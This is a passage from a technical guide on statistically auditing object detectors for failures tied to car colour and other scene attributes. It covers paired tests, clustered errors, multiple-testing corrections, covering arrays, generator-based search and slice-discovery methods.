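McNemar's test asks whether the difference could be due to chance. It uses only the 34 scenes in which the two colours gave different results. If colour had no effect on the detection rate, each of these would be as likely to favour pink as white, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

which is 22/√34 = 3.77. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if colour has no effect, is about 0.0002.

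The test has several versions, which can disagree when the evidence is weaker. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of exactly the observed split from the exact version's result, which makes the test less cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and up to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in at most 5% of cases. The exact test's false-alarm rate averaged only 2.0%, so it would miss many real differences. The mid-p test's rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The rate for the version based on z exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never rose above 5.4%.

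Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against both the exact test and a version of z with a "continuity correction". However, Düvel and Kopiez (2022) prefer the exact test in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, and the software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and the continuity correction otherwise. The version a program calculates is therefore worth checking. If a detector misses only the pink car in five scenes and only the white car in none, the exact p-value is 0.063 and the mid-p value is 0.031.

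McNemar's test detects only a net difference. A detector that misses some pink cars on snow and the same number of white cars in fog because of their colour is sensitive to colour, but the discordant counts b and c will be equal. Reporting both counts at least shows how often the colour changed the result.

### Several images of one scene

Image generators give a different picture for each random seed, so a tester can turn 50 scenes into 400 pairs by using eight seeds for each. But if the car is half behind a tree in one picture, it probably is in all eight. The formulas above treat each pair as independent, so they would make the result look more precise than it is.

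Miller gives a correction for tests of language models, in which several questions may concern the same passage of text. The same arithmetic applies to images that share a scene. Let d be 1 for a pair in which the detector finds only the white car, −1 if it finds only the pink one, and 0 otherwise. The clustered standard error is

SE = √(Σ (Σ (d − D))²) / n,

where the inner sum covers all the pairs from one scene, the outer sum covers the scenes, and n is the total number of pairs. If the seeds of a scene tend to err in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring, and the standard error grows. In three language tests, Miller found that the clustered standard error was between 1.1 and 3.05 times the uncorrected one.

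If each scene has m seeds, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the differences from two seeds of the same scene. With eight seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.1. The interval in the example would widen to about −0.5 to 11.5 points, so the tester could no longer conclude that colour has an effect.

Extra seeds still help, but they reduce only the randomness within a scene. Miller gives an example in which scores are 0 or 1 and question difficulty is evenly spread. Taking six answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the average by 5/9, and no number of answers could reduce it by more than 2/3. In BEV2EGO, Boreiko and colleagues used nine seeds per scene and took the median, so each scene counted only once. With the same formula and assumptions, nine seeds per scene would reduce the variance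 by 59%, while nine times as many scenes would reduce it by 89%.

The same problem arises if all 400 scenes contain the same 3D hatchback model. To draw a conclusion about pink cars in general, the tester needs many car models and should group the pairs by model when calculating the standard error. With fewer than about 40 groups, even this clustered standard error tends to be too small. Testing on more images cannot show how much the result would vary if engineers retrained the detector.

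### Testing 96 combinations

Suppose a tester compares silver with 12 other colours on eight types of car, which makes 96 tests. Even if colour never matters, about five of them will give a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 99%.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, no matter how the tests are related. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/96, the next with 0.05/95, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. The first limit is 0.00052, so the difference between white and pink in the earlier example would still be statistically significant if it were one of 96 tests.

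The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results, which suits a search whose findings someone will check again. The tester finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/96, and reports the first k results. This works if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0015 and 0.0024, and all the others are above 0.05. The tester would report two results using Holm's method and all five using Benjamini-Hochberg.

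Both methods require counting every test the tester ran, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. Only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were of interest, but a ranking implies all 36 pairwise comparisons, so the analysis applied Holm's correction for 36 tests. Three of the eight gaps were then not significant. Results for individual questions were not public, so the analysis had to treat the scores as unpaired. A paired analysis might have confirmed more of the gaps.

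Chandrahas also points out that when a test estimates a p-value by randomly shuffling the results R times, the p-value can't fall below 1/(R + 1). With 1,000 shuffles for each of 96 combinations, no p-value can therefore be low enough to meet Holm's first limit, however large the effect.

Neither correction adjusts the size of the estimated gaps. The largest gap among the 96 combinations is probably partly due to chance, so the tester should measure that combination again on new scenes.

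### How many scenes a small effect needs

The number of scenes depends on the size of the true difference, δ, and on ψ, the share of scenes in which the two colours give different results. For one pair of images per scene, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (ψ − δ²) / δ².

z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dividing the 5% by 96 to allow for 96 tests raises z₁ to 3.47. The table assumes that the results for the two colours differ in 8.5% of scenes, as in the example.

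| True difference | Scenes for one test | Scenes for each of 96 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 points | 213 | 504 |
| 2 points | 1,660 | 3,930 |
| 1 point | 6,660 | 15,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many scenes. Finding one-point differences in all 96 combinations would take about 1.6 million images, even if the 12 colours of each type share the same silver images. Generating them on a single graphics processor would take 19 days at one second per image, as in PUG, or more than two and a half years at SCROD's 50 seconds.

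The number of scenes needed depends on the disagreement share as well as the difference in detection rates. If the results for the two colours differ in only 2% of scenes, about 1,560 scenes are enough to detect a difference of one percentage point in a single test. The tester can estimate the share with a small pilot test. Without a pilot, the tester can use the limits given in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests. The share can't be smaller than the difference, and it normally won't exceed the value expected if misses in the two colours were unrelated. For detection rates of 97.0% and 91.5%, these limits are 5.5% and 11.0%, so a single test would need between 135 and 277 scenes.

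### When two attributes combine

Everything so far concerns one change at a time. This can miss a failure that needs two changes together, as in these constructed miss rates:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 2% | 4% |
| Green | 3% | 25% |

A tester who starts with a silver car by day and changes one attribute at a time will find that green adds one point and night adds two. Neither seems worrying, and together they should give about 5%. But the detector misses a quarter of green cars at night. The interaction is the part that the separate effects don't explain:

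I = R(green, night) − R(silver, night) − R(green, day) + R(silver, day),

or 25 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 20 points. With 400 separate scenes for each of the four cases, the 95% interval is about 15 to 25 points. If every scene appears in all four versions, the tester can calculate I for each scene and use the spread of those values instead.

A small interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. If the detector missed 6% of green cars at night, the interaction would be one percentage point when measured in differences, but there would be none when measured in ratios, because night would double the miss rate for both colours. The interaction in the table appears on both scales, because night multiplies the miss rate by 2 for silver cars and by about 8 for green ones.

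Scores reported by Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the effect of colour can depend on the type of car. With Faster R-CNN, white coupes scored 2.4 points worse than grey coupes, but white sedans scored 23.2 points worse than grey sedans. The gap was larger for sedans in nine of the ten detectors. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the detectors were tested on the same images, and the white sedans may have been in harder scenes.

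In another of their scenes, Faster R-CNN labelled a black sports car a boat when a green SUV partly hid it. Showing more of the car corrected the label, and so did changing its colour without showing more of it. This error therefore depended on both the colour and the occlusion.

### Designs and models for interactions

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen values. Four attributes with two values each give 16 versions of a scene. If one attribute is colour, half of the versions show a green car and half a silver one, so every image helps to estimate the effect of colour, as well as the effects of the other attributes and their interactions. The generator must be able to produce every combination, and the number of versions doubles with each additional two-value attribute.

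A fractional factorial design uses only some of the combinations. If a tester writes the two values of each attribute as −1 and +1, they can keep the eight versions in which the product of all four values is +1. Some effects then become indistinguishable. For example, the tester can't separate the interaction of colour and car type from the interaction of lighting and angle, so the design is safe only if they have good reason to think that one of the two is negligible.

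Regression can handle unequal numbers of images and attributes with many values. For the green cars at night, a logistic regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂N + β₃GN,

where p is the probability of a miss, G is 1 for a green car and N is 1 at night. Green multiplies the odds of a miss by 1.5 by day and by 8 at night. The interaction coefficient β₃ is the logarithm of the ratio between these, or 1.66.

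This requires some misses in every combination, because the coefficient for a combination with no misses tends towards minus infinity. It also requires a suitable form for continuous attributes, since a straight line would fit viewing angle badly if the detector fails only near 90 degrees. With 13 colours and eight types of car, a full model has 104 coefficients, 84 of them for interactions, so most will be imprecise unless the test is very large.

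The standard errors must also account for the pairing. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) re-estimated 294 regressions from paired experiments in which the original researchers had grouped the errors by individual unit instead of by pair. In an image test, the tester should group the errors by scene.

Sobol indices summarise how much each attribute matters over its whole range, without assuming a particular form for its effect. Let Y be the miss rate for a combination of attributes, and Xᵢ one of those attributes. The first-order index is the share of the variance in Y that Xᵢ explains by itself, and the total index adds all the interactions that involve it:

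Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all attributes except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

If silver and green are equally common in the test, and so are day and night, the miss rates of 2%, 4%, 3% and 25% have a variance of 91 (in squared percentage points). Colour alone explains 33% of this, time of day alone 39%, and their interaction 27%. The total index for colour, which includes the interaction, is therefore about 61%.

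These shares depend on how often each value occurs. If only 2% of cars are green and 20% appear at night, the variance falls to 2.7, of which colour alone explains 18% and the interaction 47%. The detector still misses a quarter of green cars at night, so a tester looking for rare failures should give rare values more weight than they have in traffic, or also report the individual miss rates.

Sobol indices have this simple interpretation only if the attributes vary independently. In photographs they often don't, because red may be more common on sports cars than on vans, for example. Generated scenes avoid this, since the tester can draw each attribute separately. The usual sampling method needs N(k + 2) images for k attributes, where N is often 1,000 or more. Paired images also give the total index directly. If Y and Y′ are the results before and after drawing a new value of Xᵢ at random,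 with everything else fixed, then

Tᵢ = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y)).

Because the differences are squared, scenes that favour pink don't cancel scenes that favour white.

### Swapping colour channels

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) made an early comparison of colour sensitivity between kinds of vehicle, without using generated scenes. It tested VGG16, a network that classifies whole images, using a new method that keeps only the parts of an image that the network needs for its answer. Yellow was the dominant colour in what remained of the school buses, while the minivans were reduced mostly to edges, often without their original colour.

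To check this, they swapped the red, green and blue channels of photographs that the network had classified correctly, in two ways that turn a yellow bus magenta or cyan but leave every outline in place. Averaged over the two swaps, the network still recognised 83.3% of the 21 minivans but only 8.3% of the 42 school buses. It recognised 15 minivans after one swap and 20 after the other. Even the lower minivan result has a 95% interval of about 50% to 86%, which is above the interval of about 4% to 22% for the higher bus result, 4 of 42.

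The network was clearly more sensitive to this change for school buses, but it may still have used the colour of minivans. Many minivans are white, grey or black, and a channel swap leaves those colours almost unchanged, so their pictures may have changed less. The swap also recolours the sky and the road. To adapt the test to a detector, a tester could swap the channels only inside the outline of each car, use cars with strong colours, and analyse the results for each original picture and its swapped version as a pair.

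## Searching for failures among many combinations

Ten colours, eight types of car, 12 viewing angles, five distances, six kinds of weather and four times of day make 115,200 combinations. Rendering one image of each takes 32 hours at one second per image. Making 16 images of each at SCROD's 50 seconds per image would take almost three years on one graphics processor. A tester therefore has to choose which combinations to try, either by following a fixed plan or by using earlier results to guide the search. With real photographs unlabelled by colour or type, the tester can instead look for errors that resemble each other.

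### Covering every pair of values

A covering array is a small set of test cases that contains every combination of any two attribute values at least once. Stronger versions do the same for any three values, or any t. With two colours, two times of day and two types of car, four cases are enough:

| Case | Colour | Time | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silver | Day | Hatchback |
| 2 | Silver | Night | Van |
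| 3 | Green | Day | Van |
| 4 | Green | Night | Hatchback |

Each colour appears at both times of day and on both types, and each type appears at both times. The full set would have eight cases.

The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. The 115,200 combinations contain only 820 different pairs of values, and each case includes 15 of them. Colour and angle form the most pairs, 10 × 12 = 120. Each case has only one colour and one angle, so covering all pairs takes at least 120 cases, or about 0.1% of the combinations.

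An array may need more cases than the minimum. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes an array for a simulated street with 16 attributes, including the colours and models of five cars, the colours of a pedestrian's clothes, and fog. The attributes had about 31 billion combinations and 2,562 pairs of values. The largest attributes had five values each, so the minimum by the same argument was 25 cases, but the array had 47.

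The test car used SqueezeDet to detect objects, and the researchers looked for collisions that it narrowly avoided or only just caused. They ran the 47 cases, picked the most promising, and ran another 153 simulations, varying positions and walking speed while keeping the colours and models fixed. On average, this came closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe than 200 random simulations did. In one of the 47 cases, the detector missed a white car ahead, but the test car steered around it. With slightly different positions and speeds, the same kind of miss led to a rear-end collision, so detection errors are worth recording even when no collision follows.

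### What pairwise testing can't guarantee

A detector that misses only green vans at night would pass all four cases in the small table, because no case combines those three values. In the bigger problem, there are 960 combinations of colour, type and angle, and 120 cases can include at most an eighth of them. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 960 cases, and covering every combination of four takes at least 5,760.

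The usual argument for testing only small combinations comes from software. According to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), studies of real software suggest that testing all pairs would detect 70% of faults and testing all triples 90%. Testing all sets of six was enough to find every fault in the systems examined. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that testing sets of four to six values was enough to find every fault that exhaustive testing found, but adds that there is no guarantee.

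These percentages may not hold for a neural network. A software fault typically appears every time the program receives the triggering values, while a detector may miss a green car at night in one image and find it in the next. If the detector misses the car in a quarter of the images of some combination, a test with one image has a 75% chance of not finding the failure. With 16 images the chance falls to 1%, so a tester should make several images of each combination.

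A failed case also doesn't show what caused the failure, because any of its 15 pairs of values could be responsible. The tester has to change the case's attributes one at a time, or in pairs, to find the cause.

The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the scene into attributes. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, makes this point about its own test cases. For cars, a tester who suspects that colour and type interact can merge them into one attribute with 80 values, such as "green van". Covering all pairs then takes at least 80 × 12 = 960 cases, but these include every combination of colour, type and angle. *M$^3$-Test* also judges a reduced set of tests by how many failures it exposes, because tests with high coverage can still miss faults. A tester can check an array in the same way by running every combination of a few attributes once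 and counting how many of the failures the array would have found.

### PromptAttack

Metzen and colleagues combined covering arrays with an image generator in a method called PromptAttack. It tests classifiers instead of detectors. It has five steps:

1. A person lists the attributes and their possible values.
2. A covering array selects the combinations, and a program inserts each one into a sentence such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest".
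3. Stable Diffusion generates 16 images from each sentence.
4. The classifier gives every image a probability p for the correct class, and the combination's score is the median of 1 − p over its images.
5. The program ranks the combinations, with the highest scores first.

To look for one confusion, such as minivans misclassified as snowploughs, the program instead ranks combinations by the median probability of the wrong class. As in BEV2EGO, the median reduces the effect of badly drawn images but can hide frequent errors.

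Specifying attributes in the prompt greatly changes which cars appear. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and another 40,000 from prompts that covered 100 combinations of colour, type and background equally. They used CLIP to estimate what each image showed. With the plain prompt, at least one combination made up less than 0.01% of the images. With the specific prompts, every combination made up at least 0.5%, and 89% of the images matched the requested combination.

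To test whether the ranking finds real weaknesses, they built a classifier from CLIP that distinguishes cars from trucks, and altered it to tend to misclassify cars with a chosen colour, type and background as trucks. They did this for 20 combinations, one at a time, and checked how high PromptAttack ranked the altered combination among the 100. With 16 or more images per combination, the results were close to perfect. Performance also depended heavily on the version of Stable Diffusion. An older version did better than two newer ones, which often spread the car's colour into the background.

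This is good evidence that the scoring works when the images match their descriptions. But the researchers tested all 100 combinations, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors a covering array would miss. The planted errors were also easy to describe, since the researchers defined them with nearly the same words as the prompts.

### Orange minivans in the snow

The researchers then looked for unknown errors in five classifiers trained on ImageNet. They varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background of a minivan, which gave 18,720 combinations. An array that included every combination of values for any three of these factors had 1,230 cases, close to the minimum of 1,170.

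For three of the five classifiers, the minivan most likely to be mistaken for a snowplough was small, orange, seen from behind and in a snowy forest. VGG16 classified 25% of such images as snowploughs, while ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, did so for only 1%. Metzen and colleagues take ConvNeXt-B's low error rate as indirect evidence that the images really show minivans. A third network, ViT-B/16, misclassified 300 out of 1,000. Changing only one attribute of an ordinary minivan did not cause this error, and at least three attributes were needed to explain most of the variation in the snowplough score, so pairwise testing could easily have missed it.

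They suggest that snowploughs are orange more often than minivans are, appear in snowy forests more often, and have a plough that can't be seen from behind. If so, the classifier may be relying on misleading cues, and the rarity of orange minivans may be only part of the problem.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on 16 real photographs from the web that matched the description. Each classifier called between six and eight of them snowploughs. ConvNeXt-B was wrong on six, so its error rate on photographs like these is probably between 18% and 61%, far above the 1% on generated images. The photographs are therefore evidence that the weakness exists, but they don't support the ranking of the classifiers. They may be harder than typical photographs, because the researchers chose the closest matches with CLIP and then filtered them by hand.

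The descriptions of other errors are less reliable. Four of the five classifiers were most likely to mistake a minivan for a pickup when the prompt asked for a front view, sunshine and people in the background, but many of the images contained no people. Stable Diffusion usually interpreted "lightning" as good lighting, so the errors attributed to thunderstorms were mostly made on well-lit images. A tester should look at the images before naming the subgroup. As with any result picked from many, the tester should also measure the worst combination again on new images.

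### Letting earlier results guide the search

A covering array is fixed in advance. VerifAI, a testing toolkit from the Berkeley group behind *Scenic*, can also choose each new scene based on the results of earlier ones. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) calls samplers that use these results active and those that ignore them passive.

| Sampler | How it chooses the next scene | When it suits |
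|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws every attribute from a set distribution | Estimating how often the detector fails |
| Halton | Follows a fixed sequence that fills the gaps between earlier values | Covering numerical ranges evenly with few images |
| Cross-entropy | Draws more often from values that gave bad results | Collecting many failures of a similar kind when images are cheap |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a model that predicts the result for untested scenes, and picks a scene that looks bad or uncertain | Finding a failure with few images when each one is expensive and a few numerical attributes vary |

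A Halton sequence for distance might start halfway along the range, then go to a quarter, three quarters, an eighth and five eighths. Another attribute follows a similar sequence based on thirds, so the two don't rise and fall together. Random sampling leaves larger gaps by chance, but it makes the margin of error for the failure rate simple to calculate.

The cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each attribute into equal intervals. It starts with all intervals equally likely, then shifts probability towards those that produced the worst scores. Because it keeps separate probabilities for each attribute, it can be inefficient at finding failures that depend on combinations. If a detector fails only on green cars at night and red cars by day, the sampler may make both colours and both times more likely, and half of its scenes will then show combinations that the detector handles correctly.

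An active sampler also needs a graded score. If the only result is "found" or "missed", the sampler has nothing to guide it until it happens on a miss. A fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 shows that the search is moving in a useful direction. Scenic uses the Halton sampler by default. To use the cross-entropy sampler instead, a user changes one setting and supplies a score after each scene.

Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers for generating varied images and active samplers for finding many similar failures. Most of VerifAI's early samplers either explored the whole space or concentrated on known failures. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) adds a sampler that balances the two by treating the choice of interval as a multi-armed bandit problem. It samples each interval often enough to estimate how often it produces failures, then samples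 the best ones more.

In one of the toolkit's examples, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. An active sampler varied the positions of the objects and the colour of the vehicle, and found a crash in which the detector missed the cones in front of an orange vehicle. An audit by car colour would count only missed cars, so it could overlook this error.

Active sampling favours scenes where the detector is likely to fail, so the share of failures among those scenes does not measure its overall failure rate. After finding a weak region, the tester has to draw scenes from it at random to measure how often the detector fails there. Similarly, vehicle patterns optimised to defeat a detector show a worst case rather than a typical error rate. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026)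 uses such patterns.

### Turning results into rules

A search produces a list of hundreds of scenes, each with its attribute values and a result. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues turned such lists into short rules in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019). They wrote four Scenic programs, each describing a difficult traffic situation, and tested SqueezeDet on 950 images from each. An image counted as correct if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.8. In a scene with one car, a single extra box therefore made the image incorrect.

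They extracted rules in two ways. A decision tree repeatedly splits the scenes by the attribute value that best separates those with correct results from those with incorrect ones. The "anchors" method starts from a single scene and looks for a few conditions that are enough to predict its result, whatever the other attributes are. The researchers added the best rules to the Scenic programs as constraints. The table lists some of these rules.

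| Situation | Rule | All scenes | Scenes that fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car on a traffic island | More than about 11 metres away | 65.3% correct | 89.4% correct |
| One car on a traffic island | Within 8.84 metres, in one part of the scene, and of the model Pranger | 34.7% incorrect | 87.2% incorrect |
| Three cars merging in front of a low sun | Neutral weather, before 8 a.m., one car facing certain directions and another with little red in its colour | 38.3% incorrect | 83.4% incorrect |
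| Four cars, one cutting in | Three particular car models, two of them in particular colours | 10.4% incorrect | 57.3% incorrect |

The figure rises from 65.3% to 89.4% because the rule selects scenes in which the detector already worked well, not because the detector improved. The rule is also narrow. Its F1 score on the test scenes implies that it covers only about 37% of the scenes the detector got right. A decision tree gave a broader rule, which covered about 63% of them and was right 84.3% of the time.

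The failure rules are more useful for finding overfitting to car models. Kim and colleagues tested each rule on 500 new images, so 87.2% is a reliable failure rate for close Prangers in that place. But they don't report how often the detector failed on other models at the same distance. Closeness alone might explain most of the increase, which would be easy to check by removing the model from the rule.

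The last rule in the table shows why new images are necessary. Each car's model is drawn at random from 14, so a scene has one chance in 2,744 of containing those three models in those places. The rule must have come from about one of the 950 images, with a statistical model filling in the rest. It still raised the share of incorrect images more than fivefold, but the tester would have to relax its conditions one by one to learn which of them matter.

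A rule can mention only attributes that someone recorded. In a scene with two cars, the game sometimes added pedestrians near the camera, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The recorded attributes did not include these pedestrians, so no rule could mention them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why the anchors method did worse there.

### Failures with no clear pattern

Some failures may not belong to any subgroup that a person could describe. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on about half a million rendered images of objects in 11 categories. They drew the camera and lighting settings evenly from fixed ranges, so that no viewpoint or lighting in those ranges was rare in training, and tested on new images from the same ranges.

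The standard network ResNet18 was right on 75% of test images. Its errors were spread over the whole range of camera and lighting settings, with no clear pattern. People, by contrast, have trouble with upside-down objects and unusual views.

They then started from images that the network got right and searched nearby settings for an error. Their method, CMA-Search, tries a group of small random changes, keeps those that bring the network closest to a mistake, and centres the next group on them. For ResNet18, changing the camera produced an error for 71% of the starting images, with an average shift in the camera's position of only 1.83% of its range. Changing the light produced an error for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Three transformer networks failed more often, with camera changes producing errors for 85% to 86% of starting images.

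The 71% is less bad than it sounds, because a network that is wrong on a quarter of all images will make a mistake somewhere if the search tries enough of them. With five unrelated images, the chance of at least one mistake would already be 76%. The small size of the changes is more surprising, because it means that correct and incorrect views lie close together.

These objects all had the same plain surface, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of paint colours. But it is a reason not to conclude from one failure that a detector does badly on a whole subgroup. If a detector misses a green hatchback from 40 degrees, the tester should also try 38, 39, 41 and 42 degrees. If it finds the car from all of those angles, the failure probably isn't a general problem with green hatchbacks.

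Gaps in the training data may not explain such errors either. In a simpler experiment with lists of numbers instead of images, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 misclassified examples to a training set of 100,000, and the search still found an error near every correct example. In another experiment, a network that had resisted most searches lost this resistance when they retrained it from different random starting weights. New training data made little difference. This fits the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

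### Finding subgroups without attribute labels

Every method so far needs a list of attributes. Slice discovery works on ordinary evaluation images, where nobody has recorded the colour or model of the cars. A typical method has three steps:

1. Embed: a network such as CLIP turns each image, or each box, into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers.
2. Cluster: an algorithm groups the pictures so that members of a group look alike and share similar errors.
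3. Describe: the method finds words that fit the group, such as "cars in snow".

Domino, from 2022, is an influential example. It groups images in CLIP's space by both appearance and error, then retrieves the text closest to each group (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026, *CB-SLICE*). AdaVision, also from 2022, gives a person a larger role. According to Metzen and colleagues, the person steers a search through LAION-5B, an enormous collection of web images, and follows up on the kinds of image that the model gets wrong. This can find weaknesses outside the original test set, but someone has to repeat the work for every new model.

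These methods mostly dealt with whole images. In a street photograph with ten cars, one missed car can make the whole image count as an error, and the properties of the other nine then make it harder to tell which properties are linked to the miss.

### GH-ESD

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detectors that judges each object separately. It starts with descriptions and tests them, rather than clustering first and describing the clusters afterwards. A language model generates possible reasons detection might fail, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features into further possible reasons.

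The vision-language model then looks at each object and answers whether the description fits. Its preference for "yes" over "no" becomes a score between 0 and 1:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers. Finally, the method takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them, and checks whether errors become more common as c rises. It slides a window along the sorted list, fits a straight line in each window, and keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

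The researchers tested GH-ESD with four detectors on more than 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three experts defined 21 kinds of error, such as dumpsters that look like trucks, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to a similar list for segmentation. The main measure is Precision@10, the share of the ten most typical objects in a discovered group that belong to the corresponding known group. GH-ESD scored 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, the best earlier method. It did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false detections (0.64).

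GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list, with 102 descriptions compared with HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags. Of GH-ESD's descriptions, 74% were relevant to a known group, and together they covered 90% of the known groups. Of HiBug2's combinations, 36% were relevant, and together they covered 71% of the groups. The same language model judged relevance and proposed GH-ESD's descriptions, which may have favoured GH-ESD.

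The benchmark is easier than a real audit because the researchers replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the known groups. This removed unrelated errors that could have caused false findings. An engineer should expect lower precision on unaltered detector output.

The slope test can miss serious failures on particular car colours. Suppose a detector misses 60% of lime-green cars and the vision-language model gives every one of them a score close to 1. There is then no real trend among the objects scoring above 0.5, so the test can overlook the failure. It can also flag a failure that doesn't exist. A slope of 0.2 means the error rate rises by only 10 percentage points between scores of 0.5 and 1, and a single error in a small window can produce a much steeper line. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which did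 about as well and remained stable after a correction for multiple testing. An engineer could use that version and also compare the miss rate of objects that fit the description with that of objects that don't.

To test whether a discovered group was useful, the researchers retrained a detector with more weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by a person. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. This suggests that the group was a real weakness, although the researchers did not test the effect of giving extra weight to randomly chosen bicycle images.

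### CB-SLICE

Konforti and colleagues look for the causes of failures inside the model. Their method needs a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts properties that people can name and then uses only these to choose a class. For example, it might predict "yellow", "long" and "many windows", and so classify a vehicle as a bus.

For the images that the model got wrong, CB-SLICE finds the concepts that, if changed, would most alter the model's answer. It clusters the errors by the model's predictions of those concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it. The table compares CB-SLICE with Domino on concept bottleneck models whose two stages were trained together. Besides Precision@10, the table gives the share of the whole discovered group that belongs to the known group.

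| Data set | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole group | Domino, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land and water birds) | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The columns for whole groups matter when estimating a failure rate. On MetaShift, most of Domino's top ten images belong to the known group, but most of the images in Domino's whole group don't. A miss rate calculated over the whole group would therefore mix images from the known group with many others.

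The concepts can also distinguish two kinds of error. In one group, the model classified land birds as water birds because it wrongly predicted they were medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. In other groups, the model predicted all the important concepts correctly but still chose the wrong class. Konforti and colleagues found that this typically happens when a combination is rare in training, as with blond men in CelebA. If the same held for cars, and a model recognised both "lime green" and "hatchback" but still gave the wrong class, that combination would probably be rare in its training data.

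CB-SLICE works only for classification and needs concept labels for the training images, so it doesn't remove the labelling problem. It also explains the errors of the concept bottleneck model, which may differ from those of the detector an engineer uses. Because it clusters only errors, it doesn't show how common each group's features are among all the images, which is also a limitation of an error table.

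### Subgroups that the evaluation data lack

Slice discovery can't find a failure on a kind of car that never appears in the evaluation data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It is almost as limited with rare cars. Suppose that five of 10,000 evaluation cars are three-wheeled vans, and that the detector misses three of them (60%) but only about 400 of the other cars (4%). No clustering method is likely to pick out those three misses. If the data contained no three-wheeled vans, the detector's errors would look the same whether it could find every such van or none.

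Generated images can fill this gap, but only for attributes that the tester listed and the generator can draw. A grid of colours and types would not reveal that a detector fails on cars with roof boxes, but slice discovery could if the photographs included enough of them.

GH-ESD offers a practical way to connect the two approaches, because its language model can produce descriptions of possible failures that the images cannot confirm. In the paper's example, too few objects matched "cars occluded severely by trees" to judge whether it was a real failure. A tester can list such descriptions and then photograph or generate the missing cases.

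## Deciding whether the training data are the cause

An audit, a paired test or a search may show that a detector misses 20% of green cars but only 4% of silver ones. Collecting pictures of green cars is expensive, and it is the right fix only if a lack of them caused the errors. Several other causes can produce the same gap.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Compare miss rates with training frequency across many subgroups | Rare subgroups do worse, even among cars of similar size and visibility |
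| Poor visibility | Measure contrast and sensor noise | The gap disappears among cars with similar contrast |
| Wrong labels | Have people label the same images again | They agree with the detector and not with the old labels |
| True ambiguity | Have several people label the same images separately | They disagree with each other |
| Too small a model | Train a larger model on the same data | The larger model finds the cars |
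| Chance in training | Retrain with several random seeds | The failure comes and goes |

Causes can also combine, as when green cars are both rare in the training set and hard to see against hedges. The most direct test of the data is to add or remove the suspected images and retrain the model, but it makes sense to start with checks that don't require retraining.

### Contrast and sensor signal

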